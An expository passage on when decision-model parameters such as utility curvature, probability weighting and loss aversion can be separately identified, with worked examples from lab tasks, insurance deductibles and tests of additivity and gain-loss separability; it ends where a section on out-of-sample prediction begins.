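A choice model with three parameters can have one more than an experiment's questions can estimate separately. The researcher may not notice, because the fitting software still reports a best-fitting value for each. Two terms that look like separate causes, such as the curvature of utility and the weighting of probabilities, may then be two parameters for one quantity.

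### A ratio that no data can split

Suppose a gamble pays $x$ with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise. The person has power utility $x^a$ and weights probabilities with the two-parameter version of Prelec's curve, $\exp(-d(-\ln p)^g)$, where $g$ sets the curvature and $d$ the elevation. The certainty equivalent $c$ has the same utility as the gamble, so

$$c^a = x^a \exp\!\left(-d(-\ln p)^g\right), \qquad c = x\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d}{a}(-\ln p)^g\right).$$

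The answer depends on $a$ and $d$ only through their ratio. With $g = 0.65$, a person with $a = 0.8$ and $d = 1$ values an even chance of $100 at $37.3. A person with $a = 1$ and $d = 1.25$ gives the same answer, and the two would also match on every other prize and probability. The first person gets less utility from each extra dollar than from the one before, while the second has linear utility and gives less weight to the chance of winning. Even with a million answers, we could estimate only that $d/a$ is 1.25, not $a$ or $d$ separately.

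$a$ and $d$ are not identifiable from this kind of data. Neither the fit nor cross-validation reveals this, because every pair with the right ratio does equally well on the sample and on new gambles of the same kind. AIC still penalizes the model for three parameters, although the model could make all the same predictions with $a$ fixed at 1.

The experimenter can tell the two people apart by replacing the zero with another prize. For an even chance of $100 or $50, the certainty equivalent is about $71.9 for the person with $a = 0.8$ and about $68.7 for the person with $a = 1$. The gap comes mostly from their decision weights on the $100, which are 0.45 and 0.37. Utility is nearly straight between $50 and $100, so curvature lowers the first figure by less than a dollar. Gambles with two similar prizes therefore measure $d$ almost by itself, while gambles with a zero prize measure $d/a$. An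 experiment that includes both kinds can estimate $a$ as well.

### Near ties

The two people's answers to the new gamble differ by only $3.2, and real answers are noisy. If the noise is as large as in Cueva's first simulation, which here means a standard deviation of $5, a researcher who already knew $g$ and $d/a$ would need about ten answers to this question to separate the two settings by two standard errors. With one answer, the parameters are identifiable in principle, but the estimates are too imprecise to be of much use.

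This is practical non-identification. A plot of the log-likelihood for every pair of $a$ and $d$ has a long ridge. In the exact case the top of the ridge is flat, and the fitting program may return whichever point it reaches first. In the practical case the top slopes gently towards the best estimate, and a little noise moves that estimate a long way along the ridge. The errors in the two estimates are then correlated, so someone who overestimates $a$ also overestimates $d$, and the predictions barely change.

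Choices between options add another parameter, the sensitivity $\mu$ of the logit choice rule. Suppose both people choose between an even chance of $100 and a sure $30. If the person with linear utility has a $\mu$ of 0.1, they take the gamble 68% of the time, and 81% of the time when all the amounts double. If the other person, with $a = 0.8$, has a $\mu$ of 0.27, they take it 69% and 80% of the time. A researcher would need well over a thousand answers to each question to tell these two people apart.

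Even that small difference depends on the logit rule's assumption that errors stay the same size in units of utility. Doubling the amounts doubles the difference in utility at $a = 1$ but raises it by only 74% at $a = 0.8$. If choices depended instead on the ratio of the two utilities, through the difference in their logarithms, $a$ and $\mu$ would enter only as a product and the tie would be exact again.

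Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne argue in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition* (2021) that strong dependence between parameters is especially likely in models that combine a subjective value function with a probabilistic choice rule. Most models in this literature have that structure, including cumulative prospect theory (CPT) with a logit rule. Broomell and Bhatia had already linked such dependence to the same combination in *Parameter recovery for decision modeling using choice data* (2014).

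### Recovering known parameters

Researchers can look for these problems before they collect any data. The method is called parameter recovery:

1. Pick values for the parameters and treat them as the truth.
2. Simulate a person with those values answering the questions in the planned experiment, random errors included.
3. Fit the same model to the simulated answers.
4. Compare the estimates with the true values, and repeat for many simulated people and many true values.

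Walasek and Stewart, in *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual's Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task*, applied this method to a popular way of measuring loss aversion. Participants see a series of coin tosses, such as one that wins $20 or loses $10, and say whether they would play each one. Most experiments use between 64 and 256 tosses, and the task is quick enough for people to do in a brain scanner. The model is

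$$\ln\frac{P(\text{accept})}{P(\text{reject})} = k + \mu\,w(0.5)\,(\text{gain} - \lambda \cdot \text{loss}),$$

where $k$ is a general tendency to accept gambles whatever the amounts.

Several terms have already merged in this formula. The sensitivity $\mu$ and the decision weight $w(0.5)$ appear only as a product. Walasek and Stewart also left out the curvature of utility, because the task can't separate it from loss aversion. With $k = 0$ and the same exponent $a$ for gains and losses, a person is indifferent when

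$$\frac{\text{gain}}{\text{loss}} = \left(\lambda\,\frac{w^{-}(0.5)}{w^{+}(0.5)}\right)^{1/a}.$$

With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, this ratio is 2.74. A researcher who assumed linear utility and equal weights would therefore report a $\lambda$ of 2.74 for someone whose $\lambda$ is 2.25.

The simulations show that $\lambda$ is hard to estimate even after these simplifications. Walasek and Stewart used 100 coin tosses, with every combination of gains and losses from $2 to $20 in steps of $2. They began with 8,400 combinations of parameter values, dropped those that implied similar chances of acceptance for every toss, and simulated 50 participants for each of the remaining 6,586. When the true $\lambda$ was 2.25, the estimate was below 1.99 in 30% of cases and above 2.62 in another 30%.

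The main trade-off was between $\lambda$ and $k$. On a graph of gains against losses, the model separates the gambles a person accepts from those they reject with a straight line. Loss aversion ($\lambda$) sets the line's slope, and $k$ helps to set its height. A few inconsistent answers can tilt the line about its middle, which changes both estimates a lot but hardly changes the number of gambles on each side. The simulations recovered the area under the line almost perfectly, and in an evenly spaced set of gambles that area is the share the person accepts. The number of acceptances is therefore a reliable measure of someone's willingness to take mixed gambles, but it can't distinguish loss aversion from a general reluctance to gamble.

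Asking more questions improves the estimates slowly. In a second simulation, based on median estimates from a real experiment with a true $\lambda$ of about 1.26, the middle half of the estimates spanned 0.21 after 64 questions, 0.15 after 128 and 0.07 after 640. The spread shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of questions, as expected if the parameter is identifiable but poorly measured. "Cannot" in the paper's title is therefore too strong for some purposes. A spread of 0.21 is small enough to distinguish this person from someone with a $\lambda$ of 2.25, but too large to rank people whose values differ by 0.1. The simulated choices were unusually consistent, and people who choose more erratically would be harder to measure.

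### Loss aversion without a loss aversion parameter

Separate exponents for gains and losses can also trade off against the loss-aversion parameter, $\lambda$. Suppose the exponent is 0.8 for gains and 0.95 for losses, with $\lambda = 1$, which would normally indicate no loss aversion. A loss of $100 then counts about twice as much as a gain of $100. Using a recovery study and real data, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011) found in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory* that CPT can produce loss aversion in this way when its parameters are unconstrained.

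Under these exponents, the size of $\lambda$ depends on the unit of money. If a person's $\lambda$ is 2 with amounts in dollars, it is about 1 with the same amounts in cents, because the change of unit multiplies $\lambda$ by $100^{0.8 - 0.95}$, or about one half. The predicted choices are identical. Walasek and Stewart give this dependence on units as their reason for using one exponent for both gains and losses, which makes the conversion factor 1.

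### Curvature and probability distortion in insurance

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't choose the gambles, but a market may provide suitable ones. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, studied 4,170 American households that had bought car and home insurance from the same company. Each household had chosen a deductible, the part of a claim it pays itself, for each of three kinds of cover: collisions, other damage to the car, and the home. A lower deductible means a higher premium. The researchers knew the exact menu each household had seen, and used more than a million yearly records for each type of insurance to estimate its chance of making a claim.

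Most households paid a lot to avoid small risks. Utility curvature could explain this, and so could a tendency to act as if claims were more likely than they are. The model allows both. For a premium $P$, a deductible $D$ and a claim probability $p$, it gives the utility

$$U = -\left[P + \Omega(p)\,D\right] - \frac{r}{2}\left[(1 - \Omega(p))\,P^2 + \Omega(p)\,(P + D)^2\right].$$

The parameter $r$ measures the curvature of utility, and $\Omega(p)$ is the probability the household acts on. The household minimises its average cost when $r = 0$ and $\Omega(p) = p$.

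One decision isn't enough to separate $r$, the curvature of utility, from $\Omega$, the distortion of probabilities. In an example from Barseghyan and colleagues, a household has a 5% chance of a claim, faces a $200 premium for a $1,000 deductible, and would pay up to $50 more to cut the deductible to $500. It might have linear utility and act on a probability of 10%, or it might act on the true 5% and have an $r$ of 0.00222. To cut the deductible again, from $500 to $250, it would pay another $25 in the first case but only $18.61 in the second. Half the reduction is worth half as much with linear utility, but less than half with curved utility, because the last dollars of a deductible hurt more than the first. A menu with at least three deductibles can therefore separate $r$ from $\Omega$, provided that premiums also vary for reasons unrelated to households' attitudes to risk. Barseghyan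 and colleagues argue that features such as the company's territory codes and discount programmes supply this variation.

Differences in claim probability give a further check. The table shows how much a household with a $200 premium and a $1,000 deductible would pay to cut the deductible to $500, under the model fitted with curvature alone and the model fitted with both terms.

| Chance of a claim | Average saving | Curvature alone ($r = 0.0129$) | Both terms ($r = 0.00064$) |
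|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10.00 | $33.76 | $57.20 |
| 5% | $25.00 | $75.49 | $75.28 |
| 10% | $50.00 | $130.76 | $103.51 |
| 12.5% | $62.50 | $154.00 | $113.92 |

At a 5% chance of a claim, the two models are practically indistinguishable. They can be distinguished at lower and higher probabilities, because households with a small chance of a claim paid more than curvature alone predicts and households with a large chance paid less. The researchers estimated that households treated a 2% chance as 8%, a 5% chance as 11% and a 10% chance as 16%. Allowing for this distortion cut the estimate of $r$ to a twentieth of its former value.

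The estimate of $\Omega$ is more trustworthy than the estimate of $r$. Three flexible ways of fitting the curve gave nearly the same result for probabilities up to 14%, which cover almost all the households. The estimate of $r$ moved much more when the assumptions changed. In the fitted model, only about half of simulated choices match what the household would choose without random errors. When Barseghyan and colleagues allowed preferences to vary with households' observed characteristics and then halved the assumed noise, the average $r$ fell from 0.00073 to 0.00005, while the distortion grew somewhat larger. They imposed the smaller noise as a check and didn't estimate it, so this isn't evidence that $r$ is zero. But the size of $r$ depends on an assumption about errors, as the value of $a$ did in the choice between $30 and the gamble.

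### What the insurance data leave unresolved

The curve $\Omega$ describes how households act, and more than one psychological mechanism could produce it. Loss aversion measured from current wealth isn't a candidate, since every premium and deductible is a loss and $\lambda$ would multiply them all. In a newer theory by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, people compare outcomes with what they expected, so having to pay a deductible feels like a loss compared with not having to. If $\Lambda$ is the strength of this effect and $\pi(p)$ is an ordinary decision weight, then

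$$\Omega(p) = \pi(p)\left[1 + \Lambda\,(1 - \pi(p))\right].$$

The data determine the left side of the equation, but many combinations of values on the right side produce it. With $\Lambda = 0$, the decision weight on a 5% chance is 0.11. With $\Lambda = 1$, it is only 0.057, and the weight on a 10% chance is about 0.08, so the household would be underweighting the 10% chance instead of overweighting it.

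Barseghyan and colleagues could still rule out loss aversion as the only source. Without probability weighting, $\Lambda$ would have to be about 3.2 to fit the behaviour at 2% and about 0.6 to fit it at 10%. Disappointment aversion by itself fails in the same way. They couldn't estimate how much loss aversion there is alongside weighting without assuming a particular shape for $\pi$, which they declined to do in the published paper.

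In one working paper version of this study, Barseghyan and colleagues estimated loss aversion separately and called it "nonexistent". In the June 2011 version, they wrote that loss aversion and probability weighting can't be separately identified without strong parametric assumptions. A reader who saw only the estimate of zero could mistake it for a finding about households, when it would have depended on the shape the modeller chose for the weighting curve.

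Apparent probability weighting could also come from households' wrong beliefs about how often they will make a claim, rather than from their preferences. In a laboratory the experimenter states the probabilities, but nobody tells a household that its chance of a collision claim is 7%. With one possible loss, both explanations replace the actual claim probability in the formula with the same number.

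*Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data* (2013), by the same four economists, describes a setting in which risk misperception and probability weighting predict different choices. Suppose a household insures against two losses, each with a 9% probability, and considers both policies together. If it misjudges risks, each loss's weight stays the same whatever deductibles the household chooses. Under probability weighting of the kind CPT uses, a loss's weight depends on which outcome is worse. With a curve estimated from the insurance study, the loss with the larger deductible gets a weight of about 0.15 and the other about 0.04. A loss's weight more than triples when its deductible goes from the smaller of the two to the larger, so households should tend to choose equal deductibles.

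In a simulation, 5,000 households chose one of four deductibles for each of two losses. The correlation between the two chosen deductibles was 0.70 when the households weighted probabilities and 0.05 when they misjudged risks. Even when refitted to the choices of the households that weighted probabilities, the misperception model produced a correlation of only 0.03.

This is a good design on simulated data, but real households may not consider their policies together. The insurance study assumes that they treat each deductible as a separate decision. If they do, equal deductibles would have no special appeal even to people who weight probabilities, so a low correlation would be weak evidence against weighting.

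### Remedies and their costs

Of the remedies, only better questions add information about the terms in dispute. The non-zero prize did this for $a$ and $d$, and the third deductible did it for $r$ and $\Omega$. But the best questions depend on the parameters the researcher is trying to learn. For example, coin tosses with losses of up to $20 reveal little about someone who would accept all of them. A narrow range of payoffs or probabilities can also leave one of the terms almost unmeasured, as in Cueva's simulations. A recovery study can expose such gaps, but only for the true values that the researcher simulated.

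Fixing a parameter is easier. Setting $a = 1$ in the opening example gives a unique estimate of $d$, and the predictions for gambles with a zero prize are as good as before. But any error in the fixed value biases the estimate of the other parameter. Suppose two groups both have $d = 1$, but $a$ is 0.8 in the first and 1 in the second. A researcher who fixes $a$ at 1 will estimate $d$ at 1.25 in the first group and 1 in the second, and conclude that the groups weight probabilities differently when they differ only in the curvature of utility. More data would make this false difference more statistically significant.

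Hierarchical estimation is a compromise between fitting each person separately and giving everyone the same parameters. It assumes that people's parameters come from a common distribution and estimates that distribution along with the individual parameters, which pulls noisy individual estimates towards the group average. If someone's own answers suggest a $\lambda$ of 3 with a standard error of 0.5, and the population has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the combined estimate is 2.5. *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory* reports that this kind of method estimates individual risk preferences significantly more reliably than other common methods.

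Bayesian versions also use a prior, a distribution describing what the researcher believes about the parameters before seeing the data. *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical Bayesian methods* (2025) combines prior knowledge with individual differences, and lets the amount of noise differ between gains, losses and mixed gambles. The extra noise parameters are sensible if people find mixed gambles harder, but researchers must then distinguish more parameters using the same choices.

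A prior can produce precise estimates of two terms that the data cannot separate. When only $d/a$ is identifiable, a prior that holds $a$ close to 0.9 and leaves $d$ free will produce estimates of about 0.9 and 1.125, both with narrow margins of error, even though the choices determined only the ratio. Researchers can check for this by refitting with a different prior. If the estimates of $a$ and $d$ change while the predictions stay the same, the prior was separating the terms. Reliable estimates can still have this problem, since estimates that always return to the group average are very consistent but provide little information about the individual.

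### An identified parameter may have the wrong name

Even a parameter that passes every recovery test may not correspond to a real cause. A recovery study generates its data from the model, so it can only show that the method would find the parameter if the model were true. For example, a recovery study could accurately estimate the certainty bonus that fitted Kahneman and Tversky's problems by having simulated people choose between sure payments and gambles with slightly higher average payoffs, even if real people have no such bonus.

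A term isn't necessarily imaginary because the data can't isolate it. Loss aversion may affect insurance choices even though Barseghyan and colleagues couldn't measure it separately, and a person's utility may be curved even if an experiment can estimate only the ratio $d/a$.

In the insurance study, the researchers could identify the distortion quite well but could not tell whether it was weighting or misperception. The distinction doesn't affect predictions of which deductible a household will choose at a given premium, but it matters to an insurer or regulator considering whether to tell households how often people like them make claims. Households that had misjudged the risk should respond by choosing higher deductibles, while households that already knew the risk and weighted it anyway would have no reason to change.

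## Testing whether fitted terms act independently

A recovery study also assumes that the model combines its terms in the right way, usually by addition. Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) adds the value of a gamble's losses to the value of its gains, Fehr and Schmidt subtract two fairness terms from a player's own payoff, and some reward models add a bias term to the score being learned. If the real influences don't combine additively, the fitted value of each term depends on how strong the others were in that experiment, and it may mislead anyone who uses it elsewhere.

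### What separability forbids

Economists and psychologists use "separable" for several different claims. Additive separability means that utility is a sum,

$$U(x, y) = f(x) + g(y),$$

so a given change in $x$ always has the same effect, whatever the value of $y$. This depends on the scale. CPT values a chance $p$ of winning $x$ at $w(p)\,v(x)$, where a bigger prize matters more if the chance of winning is high, so prize and probability are not additive. Their logarithms are, since $\ln w(p) + \ln v(x)$ is a sum.

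Weak separability concerns a group of goods. It requires that

$$U(x_1, x_2, y) = F(v(x_1, x_2),\, y),$$

with $F$ increasing in $v$. The ranking of combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ then can't depend on $y$. Someone who prefers tea to coffee must prefer it with or without milk in the house, although milk may improve both drinks, and by different amounts. Additive separability implies weak separability, but the reverse isn't true.

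A drug, a time limit or an instruction selectively influences a parameter if it changes that parameter and no other. For example, if a drug acts only on loss aversion, it must not change the curvature of utility or the sensitivity $\mu$ of the logit choice rule.

### A two-by-two test

Suppose an experimenter varies whether a product has a discount and whether a friend recommends it, and records how often people choose it over a rival.

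| | No discount | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 50% | 73% |
| Recommendation | 73% | 80% |

Under the logit rule, the log-odds of a choice, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, equal $\mu$ times the difference in utility. If the discount and the recommendation add to utility, they must therefore also add on the log-odds scale. The baseline of 50% has log-odds of 0, and each factor alone raises them to 1. Together they should raise them to 2, which is a choice rate of 88%. The observed 80% has log-odds of 1.39, so the interaction is

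$$1.39 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -0.61.$$

Detecting even an interaction this large takes a lot of data. With 200 people in each of the four cells, the interaction's standard error is about 0.32, so an estimate of −0.61 just misses the usual threshold for significance.

Whether the two factors count as interacting also depends on the scale. If effects add in percentage points, the two together should produce 50 + 23 + 23 = 96%, so a rate of 88% would be an interaction of −8 points. On the log-odds scale, 88% would be no interaction. The observed 80% would also be additive on a scale that assigns 0 to 50%, 1 to 73% and 2 to 80%.

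Such a scale can arise from a plausible process. If people answered about 37% of the questions by tossing a coin and followed an additive logit model on the rest, their choice rates would be exactly those in the table. A researcher who sees the interaction could therefore add a term for inattention instead of giving up additivity. They would need separate evidence about attention to decide between the two explanations, such as how often people reject an obviously better option.

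Some interactions remain under every rescaling that preserves the order of the numbers. If the recommendation made people more likely to choose the product at full price but less likely to choose it at a discount, no such rescaling could make the two effects additive. Birnbaum (2018), in *Behavioral Models of Decision Making Under Risk*, describes a reversal of this kind. Most people prefer a 90% chance of $100, and otherwise $5, to a 90% chance of $50, and otherwise $20. When the chance of the larger prize is only 10% in both gambles, most prefer the one that pays $50 or $20. If payoffs and probabilities contributed separately to a gamble's value, the probabilities would cancel in each comparison and people would choose the same payoffs both times. Expected utility can account for the reversal because it multiplies probability by utility.

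With three levels of each factor, additivity can fail even without a reversal. Let $x_1, x_2, x_3$ be the contributions of three discounts and $y_1, y_2, y_3$ those of three recommendations. If

$$x_1 + y_2 \ge x_2 + y_1 \quad\text{and}\quad x_2 + y_3 \ge x_3 + y_2,$$

then adding the inequalities and cancelling gives $x_1 + y_3 \ge x_3 + y_1$. This condition, known as double cancellation, uses only the order of the combinations, so the experimenter doesn't need to assume a utility function or a choice rule. R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey made it central to their 1964 theory of when an additive scale exists.

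### Weak separability in shopping data

Economists can test weak separability using prices and purchases, without assuming a utility function. The method relies on revealed preference, the idea that a shopper who buys one basket when another was cheaper prefers the one they bought.

| | Tea | Coffee | Milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 price | $2 | $1 | $2 |
| Week 1 quantity | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Week 2 price | $1 | $2 | $1 |
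| Week 2 quantity | 1 | 4 | 3 |

In the first week, the shopper spent $9 on tea and coffee when they could have bought the second week's combination for $6. In the second week, they again spent $9 when they could have bought the first week's combination for $6. Each combination is therefore preferred to the other, which is impossible if the shopper has one fixed ranking of tea and coffee combinations.

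Including milk in the analysis removes the contradiction. The shopper spent only $11 in the first week, when the second week's whole basket would have cost $12. The purchases are consistent with a utility function over all three goods, perhaps that of someone who likes milky coffee, but not with one in which tea and coffee are separable from milk.

Hal Varian gave the full conditions for separability in *Non-parametric Tests of Consumer Behaviour* (1983). Purchases must be consistent both within the group and overall. Each combination of goods in the group must also be assignable a utility level, and a price for that utility, so that the shopper's choices remain consistent when the whole group is treated as one good. Varian's procedure tested only one set of these numbers, so it could reject separability when a different set would have worked. In 2015, Laurens Cherchye and colleagues turned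 the search for suitable numbers into an integer program, in which yes-or-no variables record which bundles rank above which. A solver can then establish whether any suitable numbers exist, although the problem becomes hard to compute as the data grow.

Passing the within-group test may mean little, because random choices often pass it too. Suppose a shopper spends $9 a week on tea and coffee at the prices above but divides it at random, with every split equally likely. Their purchases contradict each other only if they spend at least two thirds of the money on the more expensive drink in both weeks, which happens one time in nine. The test would therefore pass 89% of random shoppers. In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed using random choices in this way to measure a test's power, which is also the purpose of Selten's area. More weeks of data help if relative prices change, but not if all prices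 rise together.

A failure is also hard to interpret, because the exact test doesn't allow for any error. Someone who switched from tea to coffee for good between the two weeks would fail it, even if milk had nothing to do with the change.

### Adding gains and losses

Researchers have repeatedly tested CPT's separability claim. Under this claim, the value of a mixed gamble is the sum of the values of its gain part, in which zeros replace the losses, and its loss part, in which zeros replace the gains.

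However, CPT adds gains and losses only when they occur in different outcomes, so the values of two gambles don't always add up. Suppose a person has linear utility and $\lambda = 2$, and gives each side of a coin a weight of one half. Winning $20 on heads and winning $10 on either side are both worth 10 to them, and losing $10 on tails is worth −10. Combining that loss with the $20 prize gives a gamble worth 0, as addition predicts. But combining it with the sure $10 leaves $10 on heads and nothing on tails, which is worth 5 rather than 0, because the loss cancels the gain on tails before loss aversion can apply. Bastianello, Chateauneuf and Cornet (2023) call this gain-loss hedging in *Gain-Loss Hedging and Cumulative Prospect Theory*.

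Experimenters can test the claim for the gain and loss parts of a mixed gamble without fitting anything. If two gambles have equally good gain parts and equally good loss parts, the gambles must be equally good. Tversky and Kahneman used this condition, double matching, as an axiom of CPT. If gamble B has a better gain part and a better loss part than gamble A, people should prefer B. This prediction holds if value is any increasing function of the two parts, so a violation rules out all such functions, including a sum.

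Wu and Markle (2008), in *An Empirical Test of Gain-Loss Separability in Prospect Theory*, found systematic violations in two experiments. HKUST's *When Gamblers Make the Wrong Call* (2010), a university's summary of the research, describes one pair of gambles:

- H is an even chance of winning $4,200 or losing $3,000.
- L is a 75% chance of winning $3,000 and a 25% chance of losing $4,500.

L has the higher average payoff, $1,125 compared with $600 for H, but 52% of participants chose H. When they saw only the gain parts or only the loss parts, they preferred L by a wide margin. HKUST reports the same pattern in 28 of 34 tests.

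Wu and Markle's explanation is that people pay less attention to probabilities in mixed gambles. Someone who ignored them completely would choose H, since its gain is larger and its loss is smaller. A smaller loss of sensitivity is enough, as a simple weighting rule for moderate probabilities shows:

$$w(p) = 0.5 + s\,(p - 0.5).$$

A person with linear utility, $\lambda = 2$ and a sensitivity $s$ of 0.9 for gambles with only gains or only losses would value L's gain part at 2,175 and H's at 2,100. Before loss aversion, they would count L's loss part as 1,238 and H's as 1,500, so they would prefer L's part in each case. If $s$ were still 0.9 for the mixed gambles, L would be worth −300 and H −900, and they would choose L. But if $s$ dropped to 0.6, L would be worth −1,200 and H still −900, so they would choose H.

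Majority choices don't prove that any individual violates the condition, however. Here are three people who each obey it:

| | Gains alone | Losses alone | Mixed gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | L | L | L |
| Second person | L | H | H |
| Third person | H | L | H |

Suppose three people choose between gambles L and H. The first prefers both L's gains and L's losses. The second slightly prefers L's gains but strongly prefers H's losses, and the third slightly prefers L's losses but strongly prefers H's gains. Two of the three then choose L for gains, two choose L for losses, and two choose H for the mixed gamble. The majority choice can therefore reverse even when each person evaluates gains and losses independently, so a narrow majority like 52% needs support from individual patterns of choice.

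Random mistakes also complicate those patterns, especially if some questions are harder than others. Birnbaum gives an example from a test of expected utility with two equivalent choice problems. When the same people answered each problem twice, 31% changed their answer to one and 20% changed their answer to the other. If the mistakes are independent, these figures imply error rates of about 19% and 11%. Even if everyone truly preferred the safer gamble in both problems, 17% would appear to switch in one direction and 9% in the other. A researcher who assumed equal error rates could mistake this difference for a violation of the theory.

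Birnbaum and Bahra (2007), in *Gain-Loss Separability and Coalescing in Risky Decision Making*, analysed individual patterns with a model that allowed a different error rate for each choice. They still found violations of gain-loss separability, so mistakes and mixed majorities are unlikely to explain the violations fully.

They also tested a rival theory, Birnbaum's transfer of attention exchange (TAX) model, in which a gamble's value is a weighted average of its outcomes and weight shifts from better outcomes to worse ones. One of Wu and Markle's comparisons shows how TAX differs from CPT. Gamble F gives equal chances of winning 2,000, winning 800, losing 800 and losing 1,000. Gamble G gives equal chances of winning 1,600, winning 1,200, losing 200 and losing 1,600. *Test Birnbaum Bahra 2007*, a published script, calculates each model's predictions, using Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters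 for CPT.

| | F under CPT | G under CPT | F under TAX | G under TAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain part | 280.2 | 258.5 | 496.6 | 551.8 |
| Loss part | −417.8 | −474.2 | −358.7 | −275.9 |
| Mixed gamble | −137.6 | −215.7 | −280 | −300 |

The CPT values add up down each column, so F must win the third comparison after winning the first two. TAX predicts a reversal, with G better in both parts but F better overall. In the mixed gamble, TAX gives the four outcomes weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 from best to worst, so the loss of 1,600 has a weight of 0.4. When G's losses appear alone, the same loss has a weight of only 0.14.

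### Repairing the theory

Wu and Markle proposed a version of CPT in which the weights can change when a gamble is mixed. This version allows the violations but keeps another property of CPT, coalescing, under which splitting an outcome in two makes no difference. For example, a 50% chance of losing $50 has to be as bad as two separate 25% chances of losing $50.

Birnbaum and Bahra also found systematic violations of coalescing. In one of their comparisons, the first gamble gives equal chances of $100, $0, −$50 and −$50, and the second gives equal chances of $50, $50, $0 and −$100. Both are worth −$25 under TAX, which therefore predicts indifference. Merging the duplicate outcomes changes the TAX values to −$15.50 for the first gamble and −$34.50 for the second. Any version of CPT that satisfies coalescing must predict the same preference before and after the merge.

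TAX predicted most of the majority choices fairly well, including where separability would hold and where it would fail. Birnbaum and Bahra didn't estimate any of its parameters from the new data, so these predictions are better evidence for the model than a good fit would be. But they had to add assumptions to extend TAX to losses, and one of them had invented the model, so tests by people with no stake in it would be more convincing.

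Another finding also counts against repairing only the treatment of mixed gambles. Birnbaum and Juan Navarrete offered undergraduates a choice between two gambles with only gains:

- A 90% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $14 and a 5% chance of $12.
- An 85% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $90 and a 10% chance of $12.

About 70% chose the second gamble, although the first gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more. CPT can't predict this preference with any parameter values, and a special weighting function for mixed gambles wouldn't help because neither gamble contains a loss.

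How often gain–loss separability fails depends on how researchers measure preferences. *Revisiting the Gain–Loss Separability Assumption in Prospect Theory* (2012) compared direct choices with certainty equivalents, using randomly generated gambles. It found systematic violations with both methods, but choices produced more of them, and the patterns differed. Certainty equivalents were more sensitive to the amounts of money, perhaps because people give their answers in money. A term added to fit one type of data might therefore fit the other badly.

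### Incentives and social preferences

Economists who design fines and bonuses often assume that money adds to whatever public spirit people already have. If a person's utility is their own payoff plus a fixed social term, paying them to contribute to a good cause can't make them contribute less.

Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes examined this assumption in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012), a survey of 50 experiments. They found that incentives and social preferences often interact. Economists call it crowding out when money weakens the social motive and crowding in when money strengthens it. Crowding out appeared to be more common.

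In an experiment that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000, Israeli high-school students went door to door in pairs, collecting for charity. Unpaid pairs collected an average of about 239 shekels. Pairs who were paid 1% of what they collected averaged about 154, and pairs who were paid 10% averaged about 219. The experimenters funded these payments, so they did not come out of the donations.

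Additivity can't explain the drop from 239 to 154 on any scale that preserves order, because the payment should only have helped. The larger payment worked better than the smaller one, so the students responded to money once it was on offer. A researcher who compared only 1% with 10% would have seen a normal incentive effect and had no reason to suspect an interaction.

Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova found the opposite in a public-good game. Telling players they were expected to contribute a certain amount had more effect when a weak financial incentive backed it up than when there was none. One explanation is that the incentive drew attention to the obligation.

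Bowles and Polanía-Reyes suggest that an incentive may reveal something about the person who offers it, signal what behaviour is appropriate, threaten people's sense of autonomy or change the preferences they acquire over time. Together, these mechanisms can account for crowding in either direction, so they have the same weakness as a flexible added term unless the researcher says in advance which one will operate.

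### Changing one parameter at a time

Experimenters can also test a term by trying to change it alone. Peter Sokol-Hessner and colleagues did this for loss aversion in *Determinants of Propranolol's Selective Effect on Loss Aversion* (2015). Participants made risky choices once after taking propranolol, a beta-blocker that reduces physical arousal, and once after taking a placebo. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which. The researchers then fitted parameters for loss aversion, attitude to risk and consistency of choice.

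Propranolol reduced loss aversion but had no detectable effect on the other two parameters. The size of the reduction depended on participants' initial loss aversion and on their body mass index, which affects the effective dose. The drug's selective effect is some evidence that $\lambda$ measures a process that the other parameters don't. If $\lambda$ were an arbitrary mixture of all three, the drug would probably not have affected only $\lambda$.

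The result still depends on the fitted model. *Loss Aversion Correlates With the Propensity to Deploy Model-Based Control* explains that researchers usually give gains and losses the same exponent in this kind of gambling task, because separate exponents would trade off with $\lambda$. Suppose a drug lowered the exponent for losses from 0.80 to 0.75 and did nothing else. A $10 loss would then count 11% less, and the estimate of $\lambda$ in a model with one exponent would tend to fall.

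Failing to detect a change in the other parameters doesn't prove that they stayed the same, especially when they are hard to estimate. A second manipulation that changed attitude to risk but not loss aversion would strengthen the case that the terms act independently, because a general shift in behaviour couldn't easily explain both results.

### Real influences in a wrong sum

Two terms can both describe real effects even if they fail a test of additivity. In the two-by-two example, the discount and the recommendation each raised the choice rate from 50 to 73% on its own, so both clearly matter. But an additive logit model fitted to all four cells estimates each factor's effect as 0.73 on the log-odds scale. The discount's actual effect is 1 without a recommendation and 0.39 with one, so the estimate is wrong in both cases. More data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise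 but wouldn't correct it.

The same could be true of loss aversion. The person who chose H over L gave losses twice the weight of gains ($\lambda = 2$), and their sensitivity to probability fell from 0.9 to 0.6 in mixed gambles. Suppose a researcher measures the 0.9 from gambles with only gains and assumes that it also applies to mixed ones. They would get the correct $\lambda$ of 2 only from gambles with an even chance of winning. They would estimate it at 2.8 from gambles with a 75% chance of winning and at 1.4 from those with a 25% chance.

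## Whether fitted terms predict new choices

If someone used the wrong estimate of $\lambda$ for new gambles, they would discover the mistake only by checking the predictions against people's choices about those gambles. Most tests of choice models don't require this check.

In cross-validation, little changes between fitting and prediction because the held-out answers come from the same experiment. A harder test is to predict the same person's choices in a different task, for example by measuring their loss aversion with coin-toss bets and using it to predict the price at which they will sell a mug. The hardest test is to apply the fitted parameters to a different population or a different kind of decision.

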